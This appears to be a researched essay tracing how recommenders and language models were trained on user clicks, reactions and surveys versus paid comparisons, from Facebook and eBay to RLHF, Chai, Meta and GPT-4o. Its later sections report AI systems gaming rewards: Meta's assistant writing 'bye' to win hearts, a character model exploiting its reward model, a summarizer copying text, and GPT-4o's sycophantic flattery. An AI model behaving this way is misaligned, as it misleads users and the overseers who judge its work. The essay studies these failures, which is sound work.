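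The company also could not tell from the count of 19 videos what it had done, because better videos could produce the same count. If the videos stayed interesting for 18 items instead of ten, with *p* still at 0.5, the user would also watch 19 but would gain 8.5 units.

The model defines value by System 2's preferences, meaning what the user wants on reflection. It shows that the same amount of viewing can come from two very different experiences. This is true even if people's reflective opinions about how they should spend an evening aren't always wiser than their impulses.

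### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the tweets at the top of each person's personalized timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. They also collected the tweets each person would have seen at that moment if the timeline had shown the newest first. Participants then answered questions about tweets from both timelines, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

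Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline, and 46% expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 38%. The algorithm's political tweets also made readers feel worse about their opponents. Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's selection over all tweets, but they didn't prefer its political tweets to the chronological ones.

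Ranking by engagement gave people somewhat more of what they said they wanted overall, but it failed to do so for political content, where anger attracts replies and clicks.

The researchers also calculated what the timeline would have contained if Twitter had ranked the collected tweets by the participants' answers. It would have had less anger and hostility, but possibly also fewer tweets from the other side of politics. Nobody used such a timeline, so the calculation can't show whether people would have liked it after a month or kept coming back.

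### Facebook's surveys and panels

Facebook had begun using people's answers in its own ranking about ten years earlier. The first News Feed, in 2006, used neither answers nor learned predictions. According to Time's *How a controversial feature grew into one of the most influential products*, engineers intuitively assigned points to each type of story, perhaps 5 for a photo and 1 for joining a group, and multiplied the points by the number of friends involved. Around 2011, Facebook moved to a machine-learning system that adapted to what each user clicked, liked and commented on.

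Two years later, Facebook surveyed thousands of people about what makes a post good. *Showing More High Quality Content* (Kacholia, 2013) lists some of the questions, such as whether people would trust the source and whether they would complain about seeing the post. Engineers used the answers to build a model that recognized high-quality posts from over a thousand factors, and added its output to the ranking score. Kacholia doesn't explain exactly how the answers entered the model, but they at least helped define its target. Before launch, Facebook measured how the change affected behavior in a one-week test with a sample of 21 million users. People interacted more with the posts that the new ranking moved up, and hid fewer stories.

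The *feed quality panel* followed in the summer of 2014. Time describes 30 contract workers in an office in Knoxville, Tennessee, and about 700 reviewers elsewhere in the United States. Slate, as quoted in Carrigan's *the rise of human centred data science at facebook* (2016), puts several hundred people in Knoxville at the start, and MarTech's *Facebook’s Human News Feed Raters Are Now Working Worldwide* gives about 600 before the panel expanded abroad. In all three accounts, Facebook paid the reviewers to evaluate their own feeds.

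A typical panelist rated 60 stories a day from 1 to 5, reordered the feed to match their preferences, and wrote a paragraph explaining why they liked or disliked certain posts. Engineers often read these comments in their weekly meetings. At this stage Facebook used the panelists' judgments for research, in effect to find out which behavioral signals to trust. The resulting changes often added more behavioral signals to the ranking. One of them, in June 2015, added the time people spent reading a post. Facebook had also learned that a like given after reading an article reflects a person's opinion better than one given before.

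In 2016 Facebook made users' judgments of stories a training target for its News Feed. Zhang and Chen (2016) report in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* that the company was asking tens of thousands of people a day to rate from one to five stars how much they had wanted to see stories. The News Feed began to combine predictions of how likely the user was to want a story near the top and how likely the user was to like, click on, comment on or share it. Facebook had found that people were happiest with their feeds when the top stories scored well on both.

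That August, Facebook added another prediction of the same kind: how informative each user would find each story. People rated stories from "really not informative" to "really informative", and their ratings helped train the model that made the prediction (Xu, Lada and Kant, 2016, *Showing You More Personally Informative Stories*). Facebook was still using it the next year, when Nieman Lab (2017) quoted a list of the company's predictions that included how likely a person was to call a story informative.

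Facebook also worked on reducing clickbait again, because its behavioral fix of 2014 had helped but had not solved the problem. Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, explain that a team at Facebook read thousands of headlines and checked one another's decisions. The team marked a headline as clickbait if it withheld information needed to understand the article or exaggerated to mislead the reader. A program trained on these staff judgments, rather than on judgments by users, learned which phrases were common in clickbait headlines and rare in others, as a spam filter does. The News Feed then demoted the websites and pages that kept using those phrases.

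By 2016, Facebook's recommender, one of the largest in the world, was training partly on deliberate judgments from surveys. This shows that web companies could learn from more than clicks, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that they trained mainly on behavior, because Facebook added the new predictions to its existing ones. Facebook didn't publish the weights of the new predictions, but it expected most publishers to see no significant change in traffic from either survey-based update, which suggests that the weights were modest or that the surveys and clicks usually agreed.

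A 2020 update to Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) describes combining survey answers with data on which posts people hid or reported, to predict what they would rather not see.

### Reports of offensive ads

Yahoo used complaints in a similar way for advertisements that looked like part of its news pages. Users could hide an ad and give a reason, such as finding it offensive. Zhou, Redi and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Pre-click Quality for Native Advertisements*, found that the rate of such complaints indicated an ad's quality more reliably than its click-through rate did. They trained a model to predict offensive ads from the text, the image and the advertiser, and an early version reduced complaints on the live service.

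The complaints served as a training target, but they belong with one-tap reactions rather than with the relevance ratings from Bing's judges, because users volunteered them. Search companies also paid people to rate ordinary search results.

### The case against surveys

One obstacle to training on survey answers instead of clicks was the small number of answers. Nearly a billion people looked at Facebook every day in 2015, so even 50,000 daily respondents would have been about one user in 20,000. As at YouTube, a model had to predict everybody else's answers, and it did so largely from their behavior. The 2013 quality model's factors included how often people hid a page's posts and which other pages its fans followed. Surveys can change what such a model is trained to predict, but most of the information about any one user still comes from that user's behavior.

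People may also give answers that flatter them. The users who told Facebook they preferred informative headlines were part of the same public whose clicks had made clickbait successful, and Netflix members gave documentaries five stars but watched silly films. Neither stated preferences nor behavior alone fully shows what people want. Someone answering a survey is in a different situation from someone scrolling on a train out of boredom, and someone paid to rate 60 stories in an office isn't using Facebook as other people do. The wish to look good also affects one-tap reactions, perhaps more strongly, because friends can see them. In a study by Karrie Karahalios, described in Time, people liked their friends' baby photos out of obligation and then hid them.

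Companies also worried that higher ratings would not keep people coming back. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had surveyed users about whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts. Objectionable posts became less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company then approved a weaker version that left more of those posts in the feed and did not reduce visits.

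*Retentive Relevance* surveyed users on whether they would come back for similar content, and their answers predicted next-day returns better than engagement signals did. The question was about returning, not about how a post affects the world, so its closer link to actual returns is unsurprising. A company can therefore find a survey question that agrees with its retention figures, but the agreement is weak evidence that the question measures what people value. At Facebook in 2020, the model had learned from deliberate judgments, and the company used the number of visits to decide how strongly to apply it.

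## Language models up to 2022: user behavior or paid comparisons

Yahoo's news bandit chose among 16 articles, and YouTube chose among videos that already existed. Software that writes text has far more options. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) puts the number of possible 20-word translations at about 10⁹⁴, given a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and the program can test only one. Machine translation researchers still adopted bandit methods, several years before OpenAI published its first language model trained with RLHF in 2019.

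### Translation as a bandit problem

Translation software usually learns from sentences that people have already translated. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) proposed learning from users' feedback instead, as online advertising does. An advertising company can't expect more from a user than a click. Similarly, correcting a translation takes effort and expertise, but a user might be willing to rate it.

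In their version of the bandit problem, the context is a sentence *x* and the action is a complete translation *y*. The feedback is a single number, the loss Δ, which is 0 for a perfect translation and 1 for a useless one. The model describes each possible translation by a list of features φ(*x*, *y*) and gives it a probability proportional to exp(*w*·φ(*x*, *y*)), where *w* is a list of weights. In each round, the program does the following:

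1. It receives a sentence.
2. It draws a translation at random according to the probabilities, so likely translations come up most often but others get a chance.
3. It receives the loss for that translation, and never sees a correct one.
4. It changes the weights by *w* ← *w* − γΔ(φ(*x*, *y*) − φ̄), where φ̄ is the average of the features over all the translations it might have drawn and γ sets the size of the step.

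Suppose a translation has a value of 3 on some feature, the average is 2, and γ is 0.1. If the loss is 0.8, the weight of that feature falls by 0.08. If the loss is 0.1, it falls by 0.01, and if the translation is perfect, with a loss of 0, it doesn't change. Over many rounds, this lowers the weights of features that tend to have higher values in bad translations.

The researchers simulated all user feedback with BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human one, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. They showed the program only the score, not the human translations. A system trained on European Parliament proceedings scored 25.8 on news. Bandit learning raised this to 27.1, compared with 28.5 for a system that learned from the human translations.

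Sokolov and colleagues also tried a "dueling bandits" method that Joachims had helped develop, which compares two translations in every round. It reached 27.3, but they objected that it required twice as many judgments and that users might not provide them.

The same group soon came to favor comparisons. In *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP* (2016), Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues conceded that the earlier algorithm needed impractically many rounds of feedback. They also thought people would find it easier to say which of two translations is better than to score one. Their new algorithm draws two translations and needs only a preference between them. It learned faster than the alternatives on every task they tried, by a factor of two to four on one task, though the preferences were again simulated.

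Researchers thus brought comparisons to language generation in 2016 for practical reasons, a year before the best-known RLHF paper. *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (2016), another paper from this group, acknowledges a research grant from Amazon, which indicates commercial interest too. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) extended the approach to neural networks.

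### Learning from a translation log

A commercial service is unlikely to let its translation system learn from users in real time. In *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, Lawrence (2017) points out that this would add delays, and that companies want to test a new version before releasing it. In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) therefore used logs in which each entry contained a sentence, an older system's translation of it, and a reward.

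Off-policy estimators normally require the old system to have chosen partly at random, but a translation service always shows the translation it considers best. Without propensities to divide by, the simplest objective is the average of each logged translation's reward times the probability the new system gives it. A program can maximize this by giving every logged translation, even a bad one, a probability of 1. If the log holds two translations with rewards of 0.9 and 0.2, the objective is 0.55 when both have a probability of 1 and falls to 0.46 when the second probability is reduced to 0.1.

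The self-normalized estimate removes this incentive by dividing by the sum of the probabilities. If both probabilities are 1, the estimate is still 0.55, but lowering the second to 0.1 raises it to (0.9 + 0.02)/1.1, or 0.84. The new system can still score well by giving a low probability to every mediocre translation in the log, which largely removes those sentences from the estimate. Lawrence and colleagues therefore added a model that predicts the reward of translations outside the log, as doubly robust estimation does.

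On German TED talks, the best version raised BLEU from 22.8 to 24.8, while training on human translations gave 25.6. Training on logs from a system that chose translations at random worked hardly any better. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that language itself provides exploration, because a system translates the same phrase differently depending on the words around it. Chapelle and Li had explained their advertising results similarly. But the rewards were again BLEU scores, which don't reproduce the errors real users make when they rate the product instead of its translation.

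### Stars and searches at eBay

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) tried these methods on feedback from real users. The shopping site eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish, and its logs contained two signals that might show how good the translations were.

One kind of feedback was a star rating for translated titles on eBay. Shoppers who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the English original and a request to rate the translation from one to five stars. The researchers had 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and more than half of the titles averaged five stars. The page asked for these ratings, so they were deliberate judgments in form, but the raters were self-selected, like people who tap a thumbs-up, and eBay had not told them what the stars meant.

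When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles, their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers gave one star to a title for bean seeds that the experts rated 4.66. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that some shoppers were rating the product, its photograph or their experience with eBay. The task was also hard, since the experts barely agreed with one another.

The other signal came from searches. When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and showed their titles in Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, eBay stored it with the query. The researchers kept 164,065 of these records and assumed that a good translation would use the shopper's words. One shopper had searched for *candado bicicleta* (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that contained *bicicleta* but used *cerradura* for "lock", so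 the title matched half the query. Clicks only determined which titles were stored. In training, each word of a translation earned a reward if it matched a word in the query, with some allowance for spelling.

| Training | BLEU | Query words matched |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 28.38 | 46% |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 | |
| Star ratings in random order | 28.19 | |
| Imitating all the star-rated translations | 34.47 | 63% |
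| Imitating only those with five stars | 34.35 | |
| Imitating all the translations in the search log | 34.39 | 63% |
| The same, with query words as rewards | 34.52 | 68% |

The star ratings worked no better as rewards than random numbers. In another version, the researchers first trained a reward model on the star ratings. The translation model then earned higher scores from the reward model, but its BLEU score did not improve, because the reward model overrated translations with serious mistakes.

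Training the model to imitate eBay's existing translations helped a lot. The ratings did not contribute to this improvement, since using only the five-star translations worked no better than using all of them. The starting model had not been trained on any product titles, so it probably benefited just from being trained on examples of them.

Imitation accounts for nearly all of the paper's headline gain of six BLEU points, and the query words from shoppers' searches added 0.13 points. The query words also reduced the corrections needed to match a human translation by about one per 100 words. The share of matching words rose more, from 63% to 68%, but the model was trained to increase that share. The comparison was also made on old data, so it doesn't show whether shoppers found products any faster.

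### Ratings and comparisons from students

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler asked whether more careful judgments would work better. They recruited university students fluent in German and English. Sixteen rated 800 translated sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale, and 14 others saw the same translations in 400 pairs and chose the better one in each pair.

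The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Adjusting for differences in how harshly students rated raised the alpha for ratings to 0.28. Students who saw the same item twice were more consistent in their comparisons (0.51) than in their ratings (0.40), but with so few people this difference could be due to chance.

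Reward models learned more from the ratings than from the comparisons. Scores from models trained on ratings had a correlation of −0.22 with the number of corrections a translation needed, compared with −0.13 for models trained on comparisons (a perfect model would be near −1). The test probably favored ratings, because it ranked translations of different sentences, and the students had only compared translations of the same sentence. But ratings also did slightly better when the researchers used the reward models to train a translation model. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons.

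The students' judgments of 800 translations appear to have improved machine translation, while 148,000 ratings from shoppers did not. But the two experiments differed in language, subject and method. The reward models trained on the students' judgments also learned from 90,000 automatically scored translations, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the students.

### What the main RLHF papers used

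*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, reports experiments on simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games, not on language. A person watched two short clips of a program's behavior and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. A reward model learned from these choices with the pairwise loss described in the section on Netflix, and the program practiced to raise the score this model gave it. People compared new clips as training continued.

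OpenAI next applied the method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues concentrated on summaries in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020). Ouyang and colleagues then trained a general assistant, InstructGPT, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022).

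| Paper | Who judged | What they were asked | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Contractors, and the researchers for some tasks | Which of two clips is better | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Workers at the labeling company Scale AI | Which of four texts is best | 5,000 per style, 60,000 per type of summary |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Contractors | Which of two summaries is better | About 65,000 |
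| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | About 40 contractors | To rank four to nine replies | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |

Anthropic's early work on Claude was similar. As Lambert describes it, a labeler talked with the model and chose between two replies on an eight-point scale. The researchers reduced each rating to a simple preference for training. None of these projects used clicks, session lengths or return visits as a training target.

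The comparisons were cheap at first. Christiano and colleagues estimated the labor for an Atari game at about $36, at the US minimum wage, and the computing at about $25. YouTube's engineers had ruled out asking users directly because of the cost, but they had to learn what each of a billion users would like, whereas a reward model for a backflip or a good summary learns one standard for everybody. That probably explains much of why a few thousand judgments were enough to train a reward model but far too few for YouTube's recommendations.

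Paid judgments also had faults. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarizer had learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, and the researchers suspected that some labelers were just checking for copied text, a quick way to confirm accuracy. They concluded that the labelers had not been judging quality as the researchers understood it.

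Ziegler and colleagues reported that they agreed with their labelers on only 46% of Reddit summaries and 38% of story continuations, where guessing would give 25%, and with one another about 60% of the time. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) is therefore a little unfair to them in stating that nobody had evaluated the reliability of comparisons in this line of work.

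### Why paid comparisons

The simplest explanation for the paid comparisons, that the laboratories had no users to observe, is incomplete. It fits the early papers well, because simulated robots have no users and GPT-2 was a research model. But laboratories without users could also train on automatic scores. The translation researchers, who had no users of their own either, mostly simulated feedback with BLEU, and Ziegler and colleagues cite many other projects that trained on automatic scores.

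The explanation is weaker for InstructGPT. By 2022 OpenAI had been selling access to its models for well over a year. Many of the prompts in InstructGPT's training data came from customers, but OpenAI paid contractors to judge the replies. Still, OpenAI may have had little user behavior to learn from, since many customers were developers who built the models into their own products, where OpenAI couldn't see what readers did with the text.

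Clicks may also be too crude for long texts, since people usually click before they read, and a click on an essay doesn't show which paragraph was wrong. A labeler's choice between two essays doesn't show this either, and like a click, it carries at most one bit of information. The choice is worth more mainly because the labeler has read both essays and knows what to look for.

Some behavior, such as typing a search query on eBay, is also more informative than a click, but a person who asks for a story hasn't typed the words the story should contain. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI cite work by Jaques and colleagues that trained a dialogue model on users' implicit preferences. They adopted that work's penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behavior, but they collected explicit comparisons.

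Paying people also lets researchers tell them what to value, which a log of clicks doesn't allow. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and the robot learned better than it did from a programmed reward. Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to penalize inaccuracy. When the researchers checked 30 of the resulting model's summaries of news articles, 29 were accurate, compared with 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. This control has limits, since the instructions didn't mention copying and the model learned to copy.

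Paid raters can also judge the model's current behavior. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on clips from the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the ball in play endlessly. New comparisons collected during training prevented this. A live service could collect new reactions from its users, but only by showing them the model's mistakes.

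Finally, some of these researchers wanted to train on considered judgments because they were worried about AI safety. Their 2017 paper links the difficulty of writing down a goal to concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values. It ends with the hope that powerful systems will serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". In a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano writes that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people evaluate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train it on those evaluations. He recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this was too expensive to be practical.

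Christiano was defending his own work when he wrote this, but the 2017 paper supports his account of the motive. His account is good evidence for why OpenAI started early, but it doesn't show that OpenAI considered engagement and rejected it. The practical reasons would also have favored paid comparisons.

### What companies would have done without RLHF research

Christiano believes that the industry would have trained on human feedback even without safety researchers, who in his view made it happen sooner. He argues that RLHF made little difference to profits at first, and that the more valuable it became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed, arguing that hardly any laboratory outside OpenAI had built a system for RLHF in the years after GPT-3, even though it was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success.

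The translation research supports Christiano on one point, since people with ordinary practical aims thought of training on comparisons in 2016 and recruited raters two years later, after shoppers' star ratings had failed. Ziegler and colleagues also cite other groups learning rewards from human evaluations of summaries and dialogue. But these were mostly research experiments, and they can't show when a company would have spent millions of dollars on labels.

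Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate examples of good conversations instead of using RLHF. According to the discussion of his essay, OpenAI had already used a similar method for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, which it trained to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated most highly. That method needs no reward model, but it still depends on the reviewers' deliberate judgments.

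Neither Christiano nor this commenter was arguing about clicks. The idea that companies would otherwise have trained language models for engagement is an inference from what they had done with news, advertisements and videos. The translation researchers came closest to saying this directly, since they expected commercial systems to learn from users. Lawrence and colleagues imagined translation systems that learn from feedback as advertising systems do, and Kreutzer and colleagues planned regular updates at eBay from "batches of collected user behavior data".

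Even these plans were meant to use behavior to find better translations, not to keep people on the site longer. The eBay results also give a reason to doubt that a company could have started with behavior alone, since most of the improvement came from imitating existing text. A company with no chatbot had no chatbot users to learn from, so it would have needed another way to make the first version good enough to attract them. Imitating existing text or paying people for judgments could have done that, and the company could still have turned to engagement once people were using the product.

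## Chatbots trained on live user signals since 2023

Chai, an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, optimized its chatbots for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company adapted InstructGPT's method, using its own logs instead of paid labelers. The researchers objected that ranking tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, and that people may find it hard to rank replies by how engaging they are.

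Chai's chatbot was GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion parameters, which the company had fine-tuned on novels because training on ordinary conversations made it bland. A smaller reward model learned to predict how users would respond to each reply. The researchers tried three kinds of label:

- Continuation: a reply counts as good if the user sends at least a set number of messages after it. If that number is two, the first eight replies in a conversation of ten count as good and the last two as bad.
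- Retries: a reply counts as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one.
- Stars: the app asked users to give one to four stars to 5% of replies.

The first two are behavioral signals, and the star ratings are deliberate judgments. For each message, the chatbot wrote several possible replies, usually four, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. Only the reward model, not the chatbot, learned from users. The launch metrics were conversation length and, for the more promising versions, the share of new users who were still chatting 30 days later.

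| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label with the largest increase in conversation length had the smallest gain in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the order of the first two rows is likely but not certain. The pattern still fits what Bing learned from its ranking bug, when people searched more because the search results were bad.

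Training on star ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%. But Irvine and colleagues report only conversation length for that test, a measure that favors a model trained to predict whether the user will continue. The ratings also contained little information, since 84% of them were the highest possible. Behavioral data was, as usual, more plentiful. Using ten times as much of it added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added 5.

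### What each signal did to the conversation

Irvine and colleagues don't report what the winning replies were like. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using logs of 3.1 million messages written by BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. As at Chai, a model learned to predict a behavioral signal and then picked the best of several candidate replies, here 20. But the researchers judged the results differently, paying crowdworkers to compare the new replies with the original model's and using another language model to flag replies that were controversial or unfriendly.

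| Signal that the model learned to predict | Comparisons won minus lost | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BlenderBot) | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User replies with 20 words or more | +12.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User's reply is positive, with 5 words or more | +6.5% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| User's reply is joyful, with 5 words or more | +9.5% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

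The second row is the simplest form of Chai's continuation label. Crowdworkers liked the resulting replies no better than the original ones, and more of the replies were controversial, possibly because provoking people gets them to answer. Choosing replies that were likely to bring joy halved the share of controversial ones, but Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as social injustice.

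Every percentage is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per row. With samples that small, the rise from 17% to 24.5% could be due to chance, though the fall to 8.5% probably isn't. Nobody tested the new versions with users, so the study can't show whether they would have kept people talking. Training for a long answer, a happy answer or any answer at all led to noticeably different chatbots, so "behavior" is too broad a category to praise or condemn as a training target.

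### Hearts at Meta

Meta later trained its general assistant, Meta AI, on one-tap reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* says the approach drew inspiration from recommender systems, and cites YouTube's 2016 paper and a recommendation model from Facebook. This is direct evidence that at least one language model team deliberately borrowed from the web industry.

The researchers first looked for a reaction that correlated with retention, and they chose hearts. Among new users, a share of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and a higher share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, and people inclined to like the product may both give more hearts and come back more often.

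Users gave a heart to about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. To have enough positive examples, the researchers put together a million replies of which 10% had received one, and trained a reward model to tell the two groups apart. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, learned from the comparisons of paid annotators. The language model then trained on all three. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight for hearts varied:

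| Weight on hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Each version answered about a million messages in the live test, and the 28% gain means roughly 1,280 hearts instead of 1,000. The biggest increases came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The model's tone became more cheerful. Its helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and safety got slightly worse at both. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so the heart model tended to penalize refusals. The researchers relied on the separate safety model to counteract this.

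The last column shows the model exploiting its reward. Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The model learned to write messages such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and its messages contained about half as many follow-up questions. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye in every message. In one exchange, the model repeatedly wished a user a wonderful day in reply to gibberish.

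Training on a reaction that users like to give at the end of a chat taught the model to end chats, which is the opposite of what Chai's continuation label rewards. A one-tap reaction can therefore conflict with engagement as well as with helpfulness.

Hearts were part of the training target and the main measure in the live test. The test shows that the model learned to get more hearts from real people, which was not guaranteed, but it doesn't show that the model served them better. The paper gives no retention figures for the three groups, although retention was the reason for choosing hearts.

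The heart model was more convincing for checking models before launch. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained to get hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta measured in live tests. The researchers recommend using it this way only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

### Paid judges of engagement

Another group at Meta worked on a product in which people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the underlying model, the first from early 2024. They state that the goal was engagement, which they measured in two ways. *Breadth* is the average share of days on which a user engages with the product, and *depth* is the average amount of engagement among people who engage at all. Suppose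 a one-week test has four people. Two never open the app, one sends ten messages every day, and one sends ten messages on a single day. Breadth is then (0 + 0 + 1 + 1/7)/4, or 29%, and depth, if measured in messages, is (70 + 10)/2 = 40.

Meta's launch metrics were engagement breadth and depth. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions for seven days each. Seven of the versions improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

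A program can't work out from a week's usage how to adjust the model's weights, so Nie and colleagues needed a different training target, a reward for individual replies. Their main reward came from trained annotators, who compared two replies and chose the more engaging one. The team also built models to predict whether users would continue within ten minutes, leave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write a comment. But it found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, while it could control the quality and mix of the annotators' comparisons.

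Some of the problems were specific to conversation. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not react to clarifying questions, so a model trained on thumbs preferred long answers over clarifying questions. Users also gave thumbs-up and hearts at the end of a chat, where flattery and good wishes are common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model could predict reactions from the topic regardless of the reply. The user's mood earlier in the conversation could also influence a model's predictions.

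Meta ultimately kept only the predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. The system wrote several replies to real messages, and these predictions contributed to the scores used to choose which replies the next version would be fine-tuned to imitate. User behavior therefore played a minor part in training, though Meta based its final launch decisions on it.

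The annotators were predicting engagement, whereas Bing's relevance judges checked it against a separate standard. This is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that deliberate judgments are a better training target even for a company that wants engagement. A paid comparison can express a considered view of what is good for people or forecast what will keep them chatting, depending on the question the company asks.

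The annotators' judgments were noisy too. In one experiment, three people judged each pair of replies. Training a reward model on such data raised its agreement with a randomly chosen annotator only from 59% to about 60%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised the model's agreement with them from 67% to 71%.

Version 12 showed that a model can exploit rewards based on human judgments as well as those based on user behavior. Before each launch, the team measured how often its reward models scored the new version's replies above the old one's. This *win rate* was typically between 50% and 65% for successful versions. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% under the reward model trained on annotators' judgments of user traffic, but 43.7% under the one trained on chats with Meta's own testers. In the live test, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had learned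 to score well on the user-traffic reward model in ways that did not please users, and its emoji use had risen sharply.

Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. One failure is weak evidence for that exact threshold, but the disagreement between the two reward models was a useful sign of trouble, and the live test confirmed the problem.

Optimizing for conversation made the model worse at mathematics and programming. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 68.0% and 86.0% for the general-purpose model it was built from. But the characters got better at following their creators' instructions, which they broke in 26.6% of replies in version 2 and 5.8% in version 8. The launch tests did not measure mathematics, programming or instruction-following, and they lasted only seven days, while Netflix allowed two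 to six months for changes in retention to appear.

### Thumbs and the GPT-4o rollback

The best-known failure of a chatbot trained partly on users' reactions followed an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called *sycophancy*.

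OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's models learn from several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI adds that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem.

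This is a weaker claim than the common one that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said that several changes may have contributed, and published no experiment that removed only the ratings. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the ratings as something the company already used to shape its models, so they were not new to its training in April. In that statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not say how it would measure that satisfaction.

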